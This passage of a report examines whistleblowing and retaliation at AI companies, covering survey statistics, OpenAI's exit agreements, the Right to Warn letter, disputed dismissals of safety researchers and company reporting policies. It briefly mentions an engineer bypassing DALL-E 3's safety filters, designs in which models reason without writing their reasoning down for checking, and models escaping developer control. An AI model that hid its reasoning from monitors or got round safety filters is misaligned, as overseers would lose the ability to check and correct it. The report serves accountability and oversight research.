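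Across these countries, 33% of employees had seen misconduct, 81% of those who saw it reported it, and 61% of those who reported it felt they had faced retaliation. At these rates, in a company with 1,000 employees, about 330 would have seen misconduct, 267 would have reported it and 163 would have felt they had faced retaliation. The 61% is the median across countries, and the American figure was 79%, according to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Spotlight on ECI Research*. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2021) also found that the American retaliation rate had more than tripled since 2013 and that the global rate had almost doubled since 2019.

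OSHA's figures are very different. The complaints it received rose by less than 3% between 2016 and 2020, and then fell. If only 1% of the roughly 150 million American workers reported misconduct in a year and 79% of those who did suffered retaliation, there would be about 1.2 million cases, but OSHA received 3,448 complaints in fiscal 2020.

Much of this gap arises because the survey and OSHA count different things. The Initiative defines retaliation as what the employee perceives to be an inappropriate negative action. Being left out of meetings could count, but employees would rarely take that to the government. Many employees also report misconduct, such as a colleague's false expense claims, that may fall outside all of OSHA's 25 laws. The tripling is harder to accept at face value, because employees may have come to see more treatment as retaliation and OSHA's records show no increase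 of that size. Employers may well have become harsher, but the survey is better evidence that many employees who report misconduct feel punished than that retaliation by American employers tripled in eight years.

### Famous cases and pharmaceutical cases

Case collections cover fewer cases in more detail. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists, one by the Government Accountability Project and one on Wikipedia. They used the Wikipedia list only to find names. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 facts from interviews, news reports and academic work. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, and 73% took place in the United States.

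At least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, but in the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. An AI company may replace its leading model several times in that period. Between 27% and 37% of the whistleblowers were harassed, and between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unfairly. Four received death threats, three of whom worked for private companies.

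Punishment helps to make a whistleblower famous, so even a random sample from a list of famous whistleblowers can overstate how often whistleblowers are punished. If employers punished 200 of 1,000 whistleblowers, and journalists wrote about 5% of those punished and 0.5% of the others, there would be ten stories about punished whistleblowers and four about the rest. A researcher who studied those 14 stories would conclude that 71% of whistleblowers suffer retaliation, when the real figure is 20%. Beri and Baker's range of 57% to 67% could be similarly inflated. Their sample is also small. Even if the lists were representative, 17 punished people out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate between about 39% and 73%.

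Selecting well-known cases distorts the figure on anonymity even more. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of those four, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later identified. A whistleblower who stays anonymous rarely gets on a list of notable whistleblowers, so the true share who want anonymity must be higher than 13%. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, though they also think distress leads some people to neglect their own protection. The same bias may cause outsiders to be underrepresented. Nearly all the whistleblowers in the sample worked for the organisation at fault, but Beri and Baker cite SEC figures in which only 62% were insiders. An AI regulator that designed its reporting channel only for employees could miss many tips, including those from outside evaluators.

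Kesselheim and colleagues avoided the bias towards famous whistleblowers in a 2010 study of 26 people who had sued pharmaceutical companies under the False Claims Act. They said their chief motives were integrity, justice and altruism, although the Act offered them a share of the money recovered. Half reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. The study has its own selection problem because it covered only successful lawsuits. People whose cases failed got no reward, and they may have suffered more and remembered their motives differently. The winners may also have misremembered their motives, since they had good reason to describe themselves as principled.

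### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

The sources agree most closely that people usually report internally before they go outside. In Kesselheim's study, 18 of the 22 company insiders had first tried to fix the problem internally. Beri and Baker's whistleblowers also moved from internal reports to external ones. Vandekerckhove and Phillips found the same pattern in 868 cases from a British whistleblower advice line, where people typically tried two or three times inside before they went outside, if they did so at all. Fame can't explain the pattern, because the advice line did not select famous or successful people. However, workers who seek advice may have met more resistance than most, and those whose managers fixed the problem at once had no reason to call.

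The estimates of retaliation seem to agree too, until one looks at who is in each group.

| Source | Whom it covers | Share who suffered retaliation | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative | Employees in ten countries who reported any misconduct | 61% (median) | Includes perceived slights |
| Beri and Baker | 30 well-known whistleblowers | 57–67% | Punishment brings fame |
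| Dey and colleagues | Whistleblowers who sued under the False Claims Act | 79% | Relies on the whistleblowers' own lawsuits |
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees who exposed large frauds | 82% | Very few people, all in major scandals |

All four figures are probably too high, so their agreement is weak evidence. A 2010 survey of the federal workforce by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had a better sample and gives a lower figure. About a third of those who thought managers had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or reprisals. The rate at AI companies could be higher, because federal employees are harder to dismiss than most private-sector workers, or lower, at least while specialists are scarce.

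All these figures also lack a comparison with people who kept quiet. Suppose that 15% of employees who report misconduct lose their jobs within a year, and so do 10% of colleagues who saw the same misconduct and said nothing. Reporting would then cause one in 20 of those who report to lose their jobs, although three in 20 would lose them after speaking up. Dey and colleagues matched whistleblowers with similar colleagues to study income, and an AI regulator could do the same for dismissals if developers had to tell it, in confidence, who had used their internal channels and who had since left. Many staff would rightly worry about such a list, and an independent body would have to hold it, because a company could use it to find people to punish.

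## What has happened to people who reported concerns inside AI companies

No agency publishes counts of reports or dismissals at AI companies, so the record consists of individual cases. Most became public because of a dispute between a worker and an employer, and in several the two sides still disagree about why the worker lost the job.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. It also forbade them to acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to a Vox article by Kelsey Piper quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the former employee had seven days to decide.

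OpenAI could hurt a former employee by cancelling her units or by excluding her from the sales in which staff turned units into cash. Its shares did not trade on any exchange, so a former employee who was excluded could not easily have sold her units.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He is the researcher mentioned earlier who risked nearly $2 million of equity, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. He wrote at the time that this was about 85% of his family's net worth.

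Piper's first article appeared on 17 May. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then published papers for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, which gave the company wide powers over former employees' units. According to Business Insider, Altman had signed the papers in April 2023, though this does not prove that he had read those passages. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested units or enforce the ban on criticism, and it removed the ban from its standard exit papers.

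Altman's claim that OpenAI never used the clause is consistent with everything that has come out since, but it is weak evidence of how many people the threat kept quiet. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and it released the people who had signed them.

### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, according to Whistleblower Network News. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including every signatory who still worked at OpenAI. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* they asked AI companies to commit to four things:

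1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

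According to William Saunders, one of the signatories, the fourth request would not let staff publish everything. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, he defined trade secrets as information that would help another organisation copy a system. Confidential information is a much wider category that includes internal discussions and safety findings with no competitive value. By his definitions, the tester could eventually tell the public that somebody had deleted 40 weapons questions, but she could not publish the model's design.

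OpenAI pointed to an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee, although The Decoder noted that Altman sat on the committee. SB 53 later made part of the second request law, but neither it nor S. 1792 adopts the fourth.

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. According to the Washington Post, they alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to a reward. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reports that five senators, led by Brian Schatz, then wrote to the company about this and about employees' claims that it had rushed the safety tests of its latest model. In the letter, published by Schatz's office, the senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation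 policies and whistleblower channels, and asked whether OpenAI followed the same practices itself.

The SEC has announced no action against OpenAI over the complaint, although in 2023 it fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million over contracts that impeded reports. The SEC keeps complaints confidential, so it may have closed the matter after OpenAI changed its paperwork, or it may still be investigating. Press coverage brought about the visible change within a week, before anybody had complained to the SEC.

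### Shane Jones and his many recipients

In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found a way around the safety filters of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its own products. He told Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. When OpenAI did not answer, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking it to withdraw the model. Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the post, and he did.

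In January 2024 he wrote to two senators, a member of the House and the attorney general of Washington state. In March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. He said that Microsoft's image tool produced violent and sexualised pictures in response to harmless prompts, while an app store listed it as suitable for everyone.

Microsoft replied that the technique he reported did not bypass the filters in its own products, and that it had proper internal channels for concerns. But two days after reporting on his March letters, CNBC found that the tool had begun to block several of the prompts he had complained about. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter and said nothing more. There is no public report that Microsoft dismissed him.

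It made sense for him to write to OpenAI, which could change the model, Microsoft, which could change the filters, and the FTC, which could act against a misleading age rating. Only the companies are known to have done anything, and the timing suggests that Microsoft was responding to the press. This is one case, and it concerned offensive pictures that any journalist could reproduce in minutes, whereas a journalist could not check the tester's logs so easily.

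### Dismissals with two explanations

OpenAI has dismissed at least five people since 2024 who say, or whose supporters say, that safety concerns were the real reason. The company denies this in every case.

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling highly capable AI, and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said he had warned the board about weak security and that this had counted against him. OpenAI replied that his warnings did not lead to his dismissal.

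In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to the summary in Demand Progress's *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), she had warned that the feature would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough. OpenAI dismissed her over an accusation that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called false, and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Even if her objections contributed to her dismissal, SB 53 would probably not help her, since harm to individual users falls far short of its threshold for a catastrophe. To be protected under California's general whistleblower statute, she would need to have reasonably suspected a breach of law.

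The best-documented case is OpenAI's dismissal on 1 October 2026 of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had campaigned for models to keep writing out much of their reasoning before they answer, as current models do, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Hindustan Times' reprint of the Wall Street Journal's account, describes how some AI staff had begun to discuss designs that would reason longer and write less down. Balesni wrote a proposal against such designs and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. Greenblatt took part in the outside investigation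 of the Hugging Face attack, for which Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact.

On 1 September a news site published details of how OpenAI's newest model, Astra, reasons. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. OpenAI dismissed the three a week later.

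They describe the explanations they received as follows:

- Korbak says that a manager told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job".
- Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations.
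- Wang says that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, had opened one sensitive message by mistake and had reported it at once.

All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the news site's source. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said that the investigation had found a breach beyond what the researchers described, and that the company does not fire anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also claims each of the three broke its policies more than once.

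Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its findings, and the deleted messages could have supported either side. Its concern for secrecy is real, and Anthropic also tells staff not to share model designs with METR. But the researchers say OpenAI gave them no written reasons, and the company said publicly that it agreed with their recommendations. The danger they were worried about lies in the model's design, which is also the company's most valuable secret, so a person criticizing the design would be talking to the same people about the same subject as a person leaking it.

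SB 53 might protect some of what the researchers did. The law's catastrophic risks include a model escaping its developer's control, and Balesni reported his concern to people with authority over him. But a court might find that a design the company had not yet adopted did not pose a "specific and substantial danger". If the reports did qualify for protection, OpenAI would have to disclose its findings to prove that it would have dismissed the researchers anyway.

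Twenty House Democrats have asked for some of those findings. In a letter of 29 October, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They cannot compel an answer while in the minority, but Democrats will control House committees from January.

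No retaliation claim under SB 53 has come to light. The closest case is a lawsuit that Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, filed in a California court in June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his allegation that a co-founder rejected his proposals for safety checks on the chatbot Grok and fired him just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. xAI did not immediately comment. Kim probably cannot use SB 53, because he lost his job in September 2025 and the law took effect the following January. That may explain why he argues that weak safety work "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, which would bring his complaints under the general whistleblower statute.

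### Resignations and public testimony

Other insiders resigned before they spoke out. In one week of February 2026, researchers who had worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic left publicly (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at the two companies, left Anthropic with a series of posts accusing both of "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to the Associated Press (*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Neither company commented at first, but within days the heads of both endorsed a slower pace of AI development.

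On 5 October, Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified to the New York City Council. Council Speaker Julie Menin called such people whistleblowers and invited other staff to come forward confidentially, according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). Under the distinction drawn at the start, most of their testimony was protest, because they gave opinions on risks that the companies openly discuss. Coxon's main claim, that humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI, is a forecast, and he revealed little that an investigator could verify.

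Protest still had effects that confidential reports rarely have. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that, according to Menin, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them. The protest may also have depended on a disclosure by others, since Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shaken him shortly before he resigned. No company is reported to have punished the witnesses, but they no longer worked for the companies and could not be fired.

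### What the companies promise

When asked at the hearing about the October dismissals, OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, said she had not been involved but that the company had strong policies against retaliation (Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). The table compares what five companies had publicly promised by late 2025, shortly before SB 53 required the largest developers to run anonymous reporting channels.

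| Company | Main recipients | Anonymous reports | Former staff | Dangers that break no law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers, legal staff, a hotline | Yes | Released from most non-disparagement terms | Breaches of its safety framework |
| Anthropic | The officer in charge of its safety policy, or directors if the report concerns him | Yes | No contract may stop them raising safety concerns publicly | Breaches of its safety policy |
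| Google DeepMind | Google's general compliance staff | Yes | No promise in its safety framework | No specific promise |
| Meta | General compliance staff | Yes | No promise in its safety framework | No specific promise |
| xAI | An internal channel, and government agencies if a threat to public safety is imminent | Yes | No promise in its safety framework | Breaches of its framework and imminent threats |

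The tester could report the deleted questions under OpenAI's, Anthropic's or xAI's safety rules, because the company had broken its own procedure. At Google or Meta she would use a channel that also handles bribery and harassment, and much would depend on whether the person who opened her report understood it. If the company had followed its procedure and the model was dangerous anyway, only xAI's promise would clearly cover her, and only if the threat were imminent. However, Kim is suing xAI, and a generous policy does not show how managers behave.

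The best-known independent rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, has a similar limit. For the summer 2025 edition, the institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, collected evidence on 33 indicators for seven companies, and outside experts graded the companies. Several indicators concerned whistleblowing, including whether a company publishes its policy, the policy's quality and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI a C. The institute found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and only after the press exposed its exit terms. Publication lets outsiders find gaps, but OpenAI's published policy did not prevent the dispute over the October dismissals.

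### Advice services and the lack of surveys

Some insiders need advice before they decide where to report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative lets workers anonymously ask independent experts questions worded to reveal no secrets. For example, a tester could ask whether it is ever good practice to remove a fifth of a test set before the final run. Psst, another nonprofit, stores people's information securely and looks for others who have noticed the same problem, so that nobody has to come forward alone. Anyone who needs to show documents is safer going to a lawyer, because those conversations are privileged. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the Right to Warn group without charge.

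These services hear workers' fears directly, but they also have their own views on regulation. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, used the October dismissals to argue against self-regulation.

Surveys could show how typical those fears are, but no survey with a known response rate seems to have asked frontier developers' staff whether they know their reporting channels or expect retaliation. An advice service can easily survey the people who contact it, but frightened staff would be the most likely to answer, just as punished whistleblowers are the most likely to become famous. Korbak's statement that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns has the same weakness, because frightened colleagues have the most reason to contact him.

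### What silence at AI companies can mean

These cases establish that OpenAI threatened people's vested equity and withdrew the threat within days of press coverage, but they are too few to establish how often AI companies retaliate. The five disputed dismissals at OpenAI would be 1% of the employees who raised serious safety concerns if 500 did so over that period, but half if only ten did. The cases also do not show that OpenAI is worse than its rivals, because it has attracted more press attention and its former staff may be more willing to talk.

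Staff may say nothing in public because they have few concerns, because their managers are dealing with the concerns they raise, or because they are afraid. An episode at OpenAI shows how hard it is to tell which. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Until the newspaper reported this, an outsider would have seen only silence, even though staff had raised concerns and their managers had not acted on them.

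Current staff are willing to speak as a group about general risks. In July 2026, more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, whereas in 2024 no current OpenAI employee signed the Right to Warn letter by name. Staff may have become less afraid, or signing may only be safer alongside a thousand others. The 2026 letter is weak evidence about someone like the tester, who knows a particular fact that few colleagues share. Better evidence should already exist inside the large developers, because SB 53 makes them give their directors quarterly accounts of anonymous reports, but the law does not require them to publish even the number of reports.
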